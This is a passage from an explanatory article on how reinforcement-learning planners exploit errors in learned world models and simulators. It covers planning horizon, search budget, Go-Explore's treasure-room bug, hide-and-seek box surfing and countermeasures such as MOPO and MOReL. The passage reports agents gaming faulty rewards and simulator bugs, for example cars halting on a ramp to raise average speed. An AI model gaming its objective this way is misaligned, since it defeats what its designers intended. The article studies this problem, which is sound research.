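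Even within the safe horizon, a planner can lose more than ε. The definition covers only cases where the policies' values differ by more than ε in both the model and the real environment. If the model rates the worse policy only slightly higher, the case falls outside the definition, but the planner still chooses that policy. The simulation lemma limits the resulting loss to 2ε.

### Shorter horizons when data are scarce

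*The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) showed that a planner can do better by looking less far ahead than the task requires. The paper separates the discount factor that a planner uses from the one that defines the task. A shorter planning horizon can save computing time, which is its only benefit when the model is exact. When the model comes from limited data, a shorter horizon can also prevent overfitting to chance patterns in the data.

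Their explanation concerns the number of policies the planner might choose. At γ = 0, the planner ignores the model's predictions about later states, so only one policy can be best, barring ties. As γ rises, more policies could be best, depending on the transitions. With 10 states and 2 actions, the number eventually reaches at least 256 of the 1,024 deterministic policies. Random errors in the model then have more ways to make a bad policy look best.

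For rewards between 0 and 1, Jiang and colleagues prove that, except with probability p, the planner's loss is at most:

(H_task − H) + 2H² · √( ln(2·|S|·|A|·|Π| / p) / 2n )

Here H_task is the task's effective horizon, H is the planner's, |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, |Π| is the number of policies that could be best, and n is the number of samples for each state and action. The first term is the loss from planning too few steps ahead. The second is the loss from the model's errors, which grows at least as fast as the square of the planner's horizon but shrinks with more data. The best horizon therefore lies between the extremes and gets longer as data accumulate.

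The formula explains this trade-off but is too loose to use for choosing a horizon in practice. With 20 samples per state and action, p = 0.05 and a planning horizon of 10, its upper limit on the loss is more than 170 in a task where the largest possible loss is 100.

Jiang and colleagues also tested the idea on 1,000 random problems with 10 states, 2 actions and a task discount factor of 0.99. They fitted each model to between 5 and 50 short recordings of random actions, or about 2.5 to 25 samples per state-action pair. In a related test with 2 to 20 samples, they compared the model's predicted return for the chosen policy with the policy's true return. As the planner's γ rose, the predicted return kept rising, while the true return rose and then fell. With more data, the true return peaked at a higher γ.

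Only the horizon changed here, and the true return fell while the predicted return rose, which is the pattern that exploitation produces. But short horizons probably did less harm in these random problems than they usually would, because each action led to one of five randomly chosen states and its effects would have faded within a few steps. Murphy's Mario program, by contrast, was almost helpless when it looked only one frame ahead.

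### Short rollouts and long horizons

A program can also keep its rollouts short without ignoring distant rewards. MBPO, a method that Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019) introduced in *When to Trust Your Model*, picks states at random from the program's real experience and follows the current policy from each one through the learned model, in some cases for only a single step. It then trains the policy by reinforcement learning on a mixture of 5 percent real and 95 percent predicted transitions. The VizDoom controller, by contrast, trained on rollouts of up to 2,100 steps.

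In MBPO, rollout length and effective horizon are separate settings. The program estimates the long-run value of the last state in each rollout, so a reward hundreds of steps away can still affect its choices. Short rollouts mainly limit where the program uses the model, because every rollout starts at a real state and has little time to drift from the data. Errors can still spread through the estimated values, as in Borderworld.

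Janner and colleagues conclude that short rollouts and an ensemble of models are "sufficient to prevent model exploitation." Later results suggest that this depends on the task. In *On Effective Scheduling of Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Lai, Shen and colleagues tried MBPO on three simulated robots in the physics engine PyBullet, and even two-step rollouts made the results worse.

Janner and colleagues lengthened the rollouts steadily during training, on a schedule they chose by hand. Lai and colleagues trained a second program to choose the schedule. At regular intervals, it could lengthen or shorten the rollouts by one step or leave them unchanged, and its reward was the policy's return in the real environment. On the MuJoCo tasks, it also lengthened the rollouts almost steadily, which agrees with Jiang and colleagues' finding that more data make a longer horizon worthwhile.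 However, adjusting only the share of real data kept much of the improvement on almost all the tasks, so rollout length was not the most important setting.

Other methods vary how far ahead they plan in different parts of the environment. In Xiao and colleagues' *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2019), the program learns how much error accumulates from each state and plans less far ahead where the total is high. They report that it learns faster than several other methods. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) similarly adapts MBPO's rollouts to where the model seems reliable. Both approaches avoid a weakness of the safe horizon, which limits planning everywhere based on the worst error anywhere. But they depend on the program's own estimate of the model's error, which could be wrong in unfamiliar states.

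### Longer rollouts with a perfect model

If compounding error were the only problem with long rollouts, a perfect model would make them much more useful. Researchers have tested this with value expansion, a method that uses a model to improve estimates of long-run value. The program follows its policy through the model for H steps, adds up the rewards and then adds its current value estimate, V, for the last state:

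r₀ + γr₁ + … + γ^(H−1) · r_(H−1) + γ^H · V(s_H)

A longer rollout replaces more of the estimated value with rewards from the model. Palenicek, Lutter and Peters (2022), in *Revisiting Model-based Value Expansion*, compared a learned model with the simulator's own physics on five standard control tasks, using horizons of up to 30 steps. With the learned model, horizons above 3 or 5 slowed learning on most tasks, and at 30 steps the program failed to solve the half-cheetah task. With the true physics, a 30-step horizon made results on that task only slightly worse. Because the horizon was the same, the difference is strong evidence that model error harmed learning. Even with the true physics, most of the benefit came from the first 5 or 10 steps.

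A larger study, *Diminishing Return of Value Expansion Methods* (Palenicek, Lutter and colleagues, 2024), found even smaller benefits. Performance peaked at a horizon of 5 steps or fewer. At best, using the true physics improved final performance by about 20 percent over both the learned model and a method with no rollouts. The learned model did nearly as well as the true physics on many tasks, so the severe failure on the half-cheetah in 2022 may not be typical. On four simplified Atari games, longer rollouts didn't help even with a perfect model.

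The 2024 study looked for the reason. Longer rollouts made individual value estimates much noisier, but neither removing the noise nor changing the discount factor restored the benefit. The average estimates were almost the same at every horizon, which suggests that the program already estimated long-run values well. In that case, short rollouts work almost as well as long ones.

Some long rollouts failed even with a perfect model. One version of the method improved the policy by calculating gradients through the whole rollout. On the half-cheetah, these gradients became extremely large at horizons of 3 or more with the true physics as the model, and at 20 or more with the learned model. Poor results at long horizons are therefore not enough to show exploitation, because they can occur without model errors.

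Both studies left out methods such as MBPO, which train on predicted transitions as if they were real. Those methods would clearly benefit from a perfect model.

### Starting rollouts near the critical moment

*WoVR* reduces compounding error while still training on the later parts of a task. It uses a video world model in place of the real environment to train policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. When a rollout starts at the beginning of a task, the model may have to predict a long approach before the robot reaches the object. By then, accumulated errors can make the model show a failed grasp as a success. *WoVR* starts some rollouts from real images recorded shortly before the point where the current policy tends to fail, so the model has fewer steps to predict before that point.

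The method was part of a larger system that also updated the world model with recordings of the improved policy. Tests on two groups of ten tasks in LIBERO, a set of simulated robot tasks, separated these effects:

| Recordings used for the world model | Some rollouts start near failures? | Average success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (policy before this training) | No rollouts | 50.0% |
| 1,500 of the original policy | Yes | 75.8% |
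| 2,500 of the original policy | Yes | 77.5% |
| 1,500 of the original policy, 1,000 of the improved one | No | 79.7% |
| 1,500 of the original policy, 1,000 of the improved one | Yes | 82.5% |

Starting near failures added 2.8 percentage points. Replacing 1,000 recordings of the original policy with recordings of the improved one added 5 points, so distribution shift seems to have mattered more than rollout depth in this test. Before the update, the policy's success rate could keep rising in the world model while lagging in the real environment, a sign of exploitation. After the update, the two rates moved closer together.

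The results on long tasks suggest that rollout depth still matters. WMPO, an earlier method that trained policies inside a video model, left the success rate on LIBERO's long tasks at 13.8 percent, while the full *WoVR* system raised it to 35.8 percent. But *WoVR* also used a more accurate video model, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from where the rollouts started.

### A short-horizon planner with little sign of exploitation

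Gradient planners are especially prone to exploiting learned models, but Spieler and Behnke (2026), in *Dream-MPC*, found little sign that their planner did so. It starts with action sequences proposed by a trained policy, improves them with the model's gradients and replans after every action. They tested a version that plans 15 steps ahead on Acrobot Swingup, where the task is to swing up a two-part pendulum. The difference between the predicted and actual returns was small over three training runs with ten test episodes each.

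Spieler and Behnke suggest that the horizon was short enough to keep the predictions accurate and that replanning corrected some of the remaining errors. Both explanations are plausible, but the researchers didn't run this test with a longer horizon or without replanning. They also caution that the model may be less accurate on other tasks.

In separate tests, longer horizons lowered performance on some tasks, possibly because the planner was looking further ahead than the model had during training. On a simple pendulum, longer horizons also made the planner's gradients much more erratic when they came from a learned model, but only somewhat more variable when they came from the true physics.

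Planning with a very short horizon also hurt performance. On a half-cheetah task, a policy without a planner scored 751. An earlier gradient planner that looked only one step ahead lowered the score to 591, while Dream-MPC raised it to 836. The two planners also differed in other ways, so the horizon may not explain the whole difference.

The small gap on Acrobot Swingup could also have come from a small search. For each action, Dream-MPC adjusted each of five sequences once, which took 75 one-step predictions from the model. An earlier gradient planner in the same comparison used 120,000. Dream-MPC also started close to what the trained policy would have done, so it had little chance to find unusual sequences that the model overrated. A test that kept the 15-step horizon and increased the number of candidates would help separate these explanations.

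## What a larger search budget adds

A search that tries more candidates is more likely to pick one whose score is too high by chance, and more likely to find a rare bug that raises the score a lot. Chance overestimates grow slowly with the budget, but the probability of finding a rare bug can rise from almost zero to almost one over the same increase in budget.

### Choosing among noisy estimates

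Suppose three plans are all worth zero, and a planner estimates each one's value with an error drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is correct on average. But the planner picks the plan with the highest estimate, and that estimate averages 0.85, even though the plan is worth zero. James Smith and Robert Winkler used this example in a 2006 paper on decision analysis and called the effect the optimizer's curse.

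With 100 such plans, the highest estimate averages about 2.5, and with a million it averages about 4.9. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Search or Scoring?*, apply a standard approximation to planners that use world models:

overestimate ≈ σ · √(2 ln N)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the errors and N is the number of candidates. The formula gives slightly high values, 3.0 for 100 plans and 5.3 for a million, but it shows why the growth is so slow. σ includes only errors that differ from plan to plan.

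These figures assume that all the plans are equally good. Smith and Winkler (2007), correcting some of their original numbers, confirmed that the expected disappointment shrinks as the plans' true values differ more.

Now suppose the true values also follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, independent of the errors. The top-scoring plan of 100 then has an average score of about 3.5, half of it real value and half error. The top-scoring plan of a million averages about 6.9, split the same way. Under these assumptions, the larger budget nearly doubles both the chosen plan's real value and the amount by which its score overstates that value.

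More data reduces σ, but it can also make people trust a model too early. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) argues that this problem is worst with a medium amount of data. There is enough data to fit a model that looks accurate on average, but too little to reliably check the decisions chosen with it against real outcomes.

### Finding a rare bug

If each independent try has a probability p of triggering a bug, the chance that at least one of n tries does so is:

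1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For the ten-press sequence in the toy game, p is about one in a million. The table compares the chance of finding it with the largest chance error among the same number of equally good plans:

| Tries | Average largest chance error | Chance of finding the ten-press bug |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.5 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 1% |
| 1 million | 4.9 | 61% |
| 10 million | 5.3 | 99.99% |

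Increasing a search from 100 tries to ten million roughly doubles the largest error due to chance, but makes the search about 10,000 times as likely to find the bug.

A rare flaw can also make the real return fall. Suppose a model is exact except for one plan in 10,000, which it scores at 10 although the plan is really worth −5. The values of all the other plans follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The planner always picks the highest score:

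| Plans tried | Chance of including a flawed plan | Average predicted return | Average real return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 2.6 | 2.4 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 3.9 | 2.5 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 7.7 | −1.7 |
| 100,000 | 99.995% | 10.0 | −5.0 |

A researcher who tested this planner with up to 1,000 plans would see a steady real return, and in most trials the planner would do exactly what the model predicted. With 100,000 plans, the planner would fail almost every time.

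Researchers also search when they tune a planner and keep the best version, so the number of tries includes the versions they test as well as the sequences that the planner samples before each action. The half-cheetah's cartwheels came from both kinds of search.

### Saved states and Montezuma's Revenge

The formula assumes every try starts from scratch. A search that resumes from useful partial sequences can need far fewer tries. If it could detect each correct press in the toy game and save the state after it, it would need an average of four tries per press, or 40 in total. Even one save point after the fifth correct press would cut the average from about a million tries to about 2,000.

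Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2019), in *Go-Explore*, built a search around this idea. They tested it on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which a player may need hundreds of precise actions to get from one reward to the next. A standard planning method scores zero on this game even when it can search in the game's own code. Go-Explore keeps an archive of situations it has reached and repeats these steps:

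1. Pick a situation from the archive, favoring those it has rarely visited.
2. Restore the emulator to the state saved there.
3. Take random actions for 100 steps, repeating the previous action 95 percent of the time.
4. Save any new situation, along with the actions that led to it. If the situation is already in the archive, replace the old route when the new one has a higher score, or the same score in fewer steps.

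The program decides whether a situation is new by shrinking the screen to a grayscale image of 11 by 8 pixels and comparing it with those in the archive. This stage uses no neural network and makes no predictions.

The team ran this search 100 times, for 1.2 billion frames each, and 57 of the runs completed the first level. The level ends in a treasure room, which the player normally leaves automatically after a short time. But a specific sequence of actions triggers a little-known bug, the "treasure room curse," that keeps the player there while gems worth 1,000 points each continue to appear. In 51 of the 57 runs, the highest-scoring trajectory used this bug.

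Few documented exploits come with a count like this. This one suggests that the search could find the bug easily once it reached the room, but that reaching the room was hard. The other 43 runs never completed the level.

Saved states made these long sequences practical to find. The successful runs needed an average of 640 million frames to complete the first level. If the program had replayed the actions leading to each situation instead of restoring it, it would have needed about 33 billion, or 50 times as many. The difference grows with depth because the replays get longer. In another version of the search, which completed up to 11 levels, replaying would have taken about 26 times as many frames for the first level and 260 times as many for the eleventh.

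That other version also shows how guidance changes what a search finds. The researchers gave it the player's position, the room, the level and the keys the player held. It favored situations on the highest level it had reached, and each lower level got a tenth of the weight of the one above. Its average score was 148,220, compared with 57,439 for the unguided version, which ran for twice as many frames. None of the guided version's highest-scoring trajectories used the treasure room bug. The bug was still in the game, but the search spent less time in the rooms where it could have exploited it.

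An exploit found this way is a fixed list of actions, which may stop working if the timing changes. *First return, then explore* (2020), a later paper on the method, notes that restoring states doesn't produce a policy that can cope with randomness. Ecoffet and colleagues give the example of an agent crossing a busy highway. In a simulator where the traffic always moves the same way, the search can find a gap for the agent to run through safely. The agent would be hit if it tried this on another day, while a longer route over a bridge would always work.

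For this reason, the team trained a neural network on the best trajectories while adding random delays and repeated actions. They had first removed the trajectories that used the bug, so the experiment doesn't show whether the network could have learned to trigger it reliably.

### Hide-and-seek

The clearest record of exploits that appeared late in training comes from the hide-and-seek game described earlier. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019), one to three hiders played against one to three seekers in games of 240 steps, and the seekers could not move for the first 40 percent. After that, the hiders earned 1 point per step if all of them were out of sight and lost 1 point if a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers' rewards were the reverse. Neither team earned anything for moving objects.

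The agents went through six strategies, each of which answered the one before. The totals are approximate:

| Strategy | Total games played when it appeared |
|---|---|
| Seekers chase and hiders run away | Start of training |
| Hiders build shelters from boxes and walls | 25 million |
| Seekers use ramps to get into the shelters | 100 million |
| Hiders move the ramps to the edge and lock them | 110 million |
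| Seekers "surf" on boxes | 380 million |
| Hiders lock all the boxes first | 458 million |

The last total comes from Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*, which reports that box surfing began slightly later, after almost 390 million games.

The agents could only move, grab and lock, and box surfing uses just the first two actions. A seeker brings a box to a ramp, gets on top of the box, then grabs it again and moves. Because grabbing ties the box to the seeker, the two slide across the floor together. Seekers had used each of these actions for millions of games, but box surfing appeared only about 270 million games after the hiders began locking the ramps.

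The discovery formula doesn't describe this case well, because the probability of surfing changed during training. Seekers had already learned to drag objects and climb ramps, which made the full sequence more likely. The hiders also made surfing more valuable by locking the ramps far from their shelters, so that seekers could no longer bring a ramp to the wall.

Baker and colleagues expected ramp defense to be the last strategy, and Bowen Baker told Quanta Magazine that they "were not expecting" surfing. If they had stopped at 200 million games, nearly twice the number it took to reach ramp defense, they would have seen no sign of surfing.

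More games alone were not enough; batch size and variety in the environment also mattered. The program normally updated its policy using batches of 64,000 short pieces of play. With batches of 16,000 or fewer, the agents never reached ramp defense in the games allotted. When the team removed the walls and always used the same number of agents and boxes, only two strategies appeared. Baker and colleagues also doubted that further training would produce a seventh strategy in the original game, because the environment limits which strategies are possible.

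OpenAI said in its account of the project that agents quite often exploit an environment or its physics engine in ways the designers didn't intend.

### Sudden shifts in more capable agents

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested more systematically whether stronger optimization leads to worse behavior, though they studied faulty rewards rather than faulty physics. They trained agents in four simulated environments on nine rewards that differed from the intended one, and varied the agents' capability, mainly by making their neural networks larger.

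In five of the nine cases, more capable agents earned less of the true reward. Four of those involved a sudden shift to a different kind of behavior. In one, a neural network controlled some of the cars merging onto a highway. The researchers wanted short commutes but rewarded a high average speed. Smaller networks let their cars merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp. This raised the average speed, because most cars were already on the highway, but the stopped cars never got anywhere.

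A larger network can represent more behaviors, but it doesn't necessarily try more of them. The closest test of search budget used Riverraid, an Atari game in which the player flies a plane over a river. The researchers wanted the plane to survive and fly smoothly, but the reward put too little weight on smoothness. As training went on, the true reward at first rose along with the faulty one, then fell.

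The discovery formula may explain such shifts. If a behavior is rare but scores very well, every small search may miss it while almost every large one finds it. But Pan and colleagues did not count how often agents tried each behavior, so their results don't confirm this explanation.

They also found a real simulator bug. When they rewarded agents for surviving in Riverraid while shooting as little as possible, some agents found a way to stop the plane at the start of the level. The game kept running, and the agents kept earning rewards.

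### More search in a fixed world model

A more direct test is to keep the world model fixed, vary only the amount of search and measure what happens when the plan runs. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *CriticJEPA*, did this with a four-legged robot in a simulated maze. They used a gradient planner and, from each of 720 saved states, carried out the plan as it stood after different numbers of adjustments. The error measures how far the robot ended up from its current goal:

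| Adjustments | Actual error after running the plan |
|---|---|
| 0 | 25.3 |
| 10 | 23.0 |
| 30 | 22.8 |
| 90 | 23.4 |

Almost all the real improvement came in the first 10 adjustments. The predicted error kept falling, and the gap between the predicted and actual errors nearly doubled, from 8.6 to 16.7.

Trying five times as many starting candidates didn't help either. The planner reached the goal in 70 percent of attempts, compared with 72 percent before. Yet across six runs, it solved 48 of the 50 tasks at least once. The search could find a working plan for nearly every task but did not do so consistently.

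When Liu and colleagues gave the model eight plans from long gradient searches, it picked the best one 12 percent of the time, about the same as guessing. When they gave it eight action sequences from recorded behavior, it picked the best one 27 percent of the time. A long search selects for low predicted error, so the plans it produces probably differ more in how wrong the model is about them than in how good they are.

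Other experiments found large benefits from more search. *WA-JEPA* (2026) and *When to Refine* (2026) varied the number of rounds of the cross-entropy method on pushing a block (PushT) and moving a cube with a robot arm (Cube):

| Source and task | Rounds of search | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| *WA-JEPA*, PushT | 1 | 14% |
| *WA-JEPA*, PushT | 10 | 94% |
| *WA-JEPA*, PushT | 30 | No further gain |
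| *When to Refine*, PushT | 5 | 47% |
| *When to Refine*, PushT | 15 | 94% |
| *When to Refine*, Cube | 5 | 78% |
| *When to Refine*, Cube | 30 | 78% |

*Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (2026) found similar differences between tasks. When the planner did not replan, a wider search raised success from 12.5 to 67.4 percent on PushT, but only from 61.8 to 77.1 percent on the PointMaze navigation task.

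Jia and colleagues explain why the results vary so much. On tasks with a known solution, they compared the planner's score for that solution with its scores for the plans it had tried. If the known solution scored better than all of them, the search had missed a plan that the planner would have chosen. If a failed plan scored at least as well, the model's scoring was at fault.

On PushT, 29 of the 34 failures with the world model DINO-WM were search failures. On Metaworld, a set of robot-arm tasks, the known solution never scored better than the planner's candidates. The measure of distance from the goal did not cause the Metaworld failures, because it separated successes from failures well when applied to the real outcomes, scoring 0.94 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When applied to the model's predictions of the same outcomes, it scored only 0.54.

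A search four times as large brought the real outcome closer to the goal only on tasks where search failures were more common than scoring failures, and the improvement was clear only for DINO-WM. The task alone doesn't determine which kind is more common, since reducing the numerical precision of the PushT models turned most of their failures into scoring failures.

### Easy bugs and better data

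A small budget gives little protection against a bug that is easy to trigger. If one try in a hundred triggers it, a search of 300 tries has a 95 percent chance of finding it. The bug in Feldt's aircraft brake simulation seems to have been this easy to trigger, since the overflow produced nearly perfect scores almost at once. Limiting the search would still have let through brakes that exploited the overflow, and it would have made a good brake harder to find.

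A larger budget can also reduce exploitation if researchers use it for real data. In *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions*, Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues (2026) compared the two uses on a simulated task where a robot pushes a block toward a target. They measured regret, the return lost by not choosing the best available action, on a scale where the best action scores 0 and a random one averages 1.

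In the training data, the robot usually took a default action. When 5 percent of the recordings showed other actions, scoring 128 candidates instead of 16 reduced the regret of a standard video model from 0.45 to 0.30. When only 0.5 percent did, regret was about the same with 128 candidates (0.77) as with 16 (0.75). Scoring more candidates couldn't make up for how little information the model had about the actions it was comparing.

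The team then collected 300 new recordings for the model with the least varied data. Regret fell from 0.73 to 0.29 when the recordings covered actions missing from the original data, and to 0.38 when they showed more of the robot's usual behavior. Even poorly chosen data therefore helped far more than extra search.

New data can correct a world model only if they come from an environment without the flaw, unlike the half-cheetah's recordings from MuJoCo.

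### How depth and budget interact

The planning horizon determines which sequences a planner can score, and the budget determines how many it tries. Suppose a planner samples random sequences from the start of the toy game. With a horizon of 9, no sequence can contain the whole ten-press trigger, however many the planner tries. With a horizon of 10, the planner has about a 9 percent chance of finding the bug in 100,000 tries. With a horizon of 20, the trigger can start at any of 11 positions, and the chance rises to about 65 percent. Each try then takes twice as many simulated steps, but the planner is still more likely to find the bug than with a horizon of 10 and the same total number of steps.

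The safe horizon in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* does not depend on the search budget, because it is based on whether a badly misranked pair of policies can exist, however hard that pair is to find.

A longer horizon can also increase chance errors much faster than a larger budget does. If a model makes independent errors of the same size at every step, the standard deviation of their total grows with the square root of the horizon. Looking four times as far ahead therefore doubles the largest overestimate. A planner that tries 100 plans would have to try about two million to get the same increase. If errors at different steps tend to have the same sign, their total grows even faster with the horizon.

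More search may achieve little if the planner is aiming too far ahead. *Aim Short to Reach Far* (2026) gave a planner either the final goal or a nearer target that a trained network had proposed, and left the world model unchanged. The percentages are success rates:

| Task and target | 1 round of search | 30 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Cube, final goal | 3.9% | 7.0% |
| Cube, nearer target | 11.7% | 62.5% |
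| PushT, final goal | 1.6% | 2.3% |
| PushT, nearer target | 3.9% | 52.3% |

These are real successes, but the same should hold for exploits. A large budget can't direct a planner toward a bug if the planner's score stays the same as it gets closer.

Guidance matters more as the required sequence gets longer. In the toy game, a blind search of a million tries has a 61 percent chance of finding a 10-press trigger, a 21 percent chance with 11 presses and about a 0.1 percent chance with 15. A search that saves its place after each correct press needs an average of 60 tries to find all 15. Go-Explore explored in random bursts of 100 steps, but it started new bursts from saved states and so built trajectories of up to 18,000 steps in Pitfall, another Atari game.

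Guidance can also keep a search away from false gains. *Back on Track* (2026) describes a planner that samples its candidates around the action an existing policy would take. This made the planner less likely to exploit errors in its world model, though it could still reach some of them.

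## Countermeasures and how well they hold

An exploit needs an error in the simulator or model. It also needs a search that can reach the error, looks far enough ahead to value it and tries enough candidates to find it. Each countermeasure acts on one of these conditions:

| Countermeasure | What it changes |
|---|---|
| Patching the code | The error |
| Noise and randomized physics | Access to the error, by making it less dependable |
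| Penalties for uncertainty | Access, by making unfamiliar predictions less rewarding |
| New data or human judgments | The error, in a learned model |
| Scores for hallucinated video | Access, by reducing the reward for false success |
| Choosing at random among good candidates | The effect of the search budget |
| Optimizing one step at a time | The depth |

### Patching and rerunning

The usual response to an exploit is to fix the flaw and run the search again. Brenner and colleagues did this twice with their solar panels, once for the floating panels and once for the slivers. A search reports its best-scoring candidates, so the flaw that raises scores the most can hide the others until someone fixes it. In the carbon search, the results after the first fix broke a different physical law.

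Repeatedly patching a simulator can eventually leave a real improvement, such as Brenner and colleagues' gain of 2.9 percent. But a search that finds no bugs rules out only those that a search of its size would probably have found, so a larger search may still exploit others. If one try in 100,000 triggers a remaining bug, a test of 10,000 independent tries has a 90 percent chance of missing it, while a search of a million tries is almost certain to find it.

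*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) says that patching requires someone to notice that the behavior is bad, design a fix that doesn't break the program's useful behavior, and replace the old program before it does serious harm. The passage is about faulty rewards, but the first two conditions apply equally to simulators. Q\*bert shows that noticing an exploit isn't enough, because the researchers saw the blinking cubes but couldn't say which jumps caused them. A fix can also be too broad. The half-cheetah rule against tipping too far, for example, could exclude a legitimate recovery from a stumble.

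### Noise and randomized physics

Adding noise to a simulator makes its errors harder to exploit, though it doesn't remove them. In 1995, Nick Jakobi, Phil Husbands and Inman Harvey tested this with the Khepera, a small two-wheeled robot. They evolved neural networks to avoid obstacles and seek light in simulations with different levels of noise, then ran the networks on the real robot. Behavior carried over best when the simulated noise was about as strong as the real noise. Too much noise caused problems because evolution could find behaviors that depended on it.

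The toy game shows what noise does to a sequence exploit. Suppose the game replaces each press with a random one 10 percent of the time. The intended button then goes through with probability 0.925, since the random press is sometimes the right one, and all ten presses go through with probability:

0.925¹⁰ ≈ 0.46

Even with noise, the million-point bug is worth an average of about 460,000 points per attempt, so a planner would still choose it. A trigger of 100 presses would succeed only 0.04 percent of the time, but so would any legitimate plan that needed 100 exact presses. Noise therefore works best against long exploits that require exact actions, in tasks that can be solved without such precision. Raising the temperature of the learned model in VizDoom similarly added randomness, but too much of it lowered the score in the real environment.

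Domain randomization changes properties of the simulator, such as friction, mass and motor strength, in each training episode, so the program has to find behavior that works across many versions of the physics. OpenAI used this in 2018 to train a robot hand to turn a block to a series of target positions. On the physical hand, a policy trained with randomization reached a median of 13 targets in a row, compared with zero for one trained without it. But reaching similar performance in simulation took about 100 years of simulated experience with randomization, compared with about three years without.

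Randomization does little against an error that every version of the simulator shares. The Euler method multiplies a spring's energy by 1 + h²ω² at each step, so the spring gains energy whatever the time step h. Varying h between 0.005 and 0.015 seconds instead of fixing it at 0.01 would raise the average energy gain per step by about 8 percent, because the gain depends on the square of h.

Averaging scores over versions can also favor an exploit. If a trick earns 100 points in a fifth of the versions and loses 5 in the rest, its average is 16, so a search would prefer it to legitimate behavior that earns 10 in every version. Scoring each behavior by its worst version would reject the trick, but it would also favor overly cautious behavior.

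### Penalties for uncertainty

Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy from a fixed set of recordings, without acting in the environment, so no new data correct a prediction that the policy has learned to exploit. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, kept the short rollouts of MBPO but subtracted a penalty from every predicted reward:

penalized reward = r̂(s, a) − λ · u(s, a)

Here r̂ is the predicted reward, u is the estimated uncertainty about the next step and λ sets the size of the penalty. MOPO uses the same kind of ensemble as PETS and sets u to the largest spread that any of its networks predicts. This spread differs from disagreement between the networks' means, and it can be large even where the model correctly predicts that the environment is random.

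The argument for the penalty starts from an exact formula for the error in a policy's return. Let G(s, a) be the true value of the state that the model predicts next, minus the true value of the state that would really follow, both averaged over any randomness. Then:

predicted return − true return = γ × (expected discounted sum of G along the model's own rollouts)

If the penalty λ · u is always at least γ · |G|, the penalized return is a lower bound on the true return, so a policy can't look good only because of model errors. Yu and colleagues also prove that the chosen policy's true return is at least any other policy's true return minus twice the total penalty that the other policy would incur in the model.

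The proof assumes that the estimate u never understates the model's error, but MOPO's estimate has no such guarantee. The theoretical penalty can also be very large. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, an error of one percentage point in the predicted probabilities would require a penalty of 0.99, nearly the largest reward available in a step. In practice, Yu and colleagues tune λ.

*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) uses a cutoff instead of a soft penalty. It trains four networks and measures the largest distance between any two of their predictions. If that distance exceeds a threshold, the model sends the policy to an extra state called HALT, where it stays and receives a negative reward at every step. A large enough false reward later in the rollout can outweigh a soft penalty, but a policy in HALT can't go on to collect that reward. Yu and colleagues point out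 that a soft penalty has the advantage of letting a policy take a few risky steps and return to familiar states.

Both teams tested their methods on D4RL, a set of benchmark recordings of simulated robots. Scores run from roughly 0 for random behavior to 100 for an expert. "Mixed" recordings come from the whole training history of a partly trained policy, and "medium-expert" recordings combine a fully trained policy with a weaker one:

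| Recordings | Imitation | MBPO, no penalty | MOPO | MOReL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah, mixed | 38.4 | 47.3 | 53.1 | 40.2 |
| Hopper, mixed | 11.8 | 49.8 | 67.5 | 93.6 |
| Half-cheetah, medium-expert | 35.8 | 9.7 | 63.3 | 53.3 |
| Walker, medium-expert | 6.4 | 7.6 | 44.6 | 95.6 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 111.9 | 56.0 | 23.7 | 108.7 |

MOPO beat unpenalized MBPO on 11 of the 12 sets of recordings. The exception was the medium-expert set for the hopper, a one-legged robot. The penalty cut the score there by more than half, although imitating the recordings would have matched an expert. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) similarly notes that MOPO often fails to recover expert performance present in its data.

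The penalty still let the policy go beyond the behavior it had seen. Yu and colleagues took recordings of a half-cheetah learning to run and changed the reward to favor jumping. MOPO earned an average return of 4,017, compared with 2,971 for MBPO and 1,809 for the best recorded episode. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) later combined the penalty with PPO, a common policy-optimization method, for use on real robots.

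The clearest evidence that a countermeasure can prevent exploitation comes from Kidambi and colleagues, who ran the same optimizer with and without HALT. Without it, the policy improved at first, but on three of the four robots its real return could fall sharply after a few hundred updates. With HALT, the real return rose almost steadily, and the return in the pessimistic model never substantially exceeded the real one. Stopping the plain optimizer early would also have avoided the fall, but knowing when to stop would have required testing the policy in the real environment.

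Pessimism makes the result depend heavily on the recorded data. MOReL reached a return of 3,663 on a four-legged robot when the data came from a partly trained policy, but only 1,001 when the data came from random actions. If the best behavior passes through states missing from the data, HALT rules it out along with the exploits.

### Errors that look certain

Disagreement within an ensemble reveals only the errors that its members don't share. The error of network i can be written as b + eᵢ, where b is common to all the networks and eᵢ is specific to network i. Subtracting one network's prediction from another's cancels b. If b is 1 and the individual errors are around 0.1, the networks differ by roughly 0.1 while all of them are wrong by about 1, no matter how many networks are in the ensemble.

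Networks trained separately on the same faulty data are likely to share errors. Those trained on Tian and colleagues' Wall recordings would probably all have learned the faulty positions, and their agreement would have made the wrong predictions look reliable.

A buggy physics engine computes one next state with no estimate of uncertainty, so its output for a twitching swimmer has the same form as its output for a paddling one. Training an ensemble on the engine's output and penalizing disagreement doesn't solve the problem. As the half-cheetah cartwheeled more often, the ensemble would have trained on more cartwheels, its predictions would have converged, and the penalty would have shrunk.

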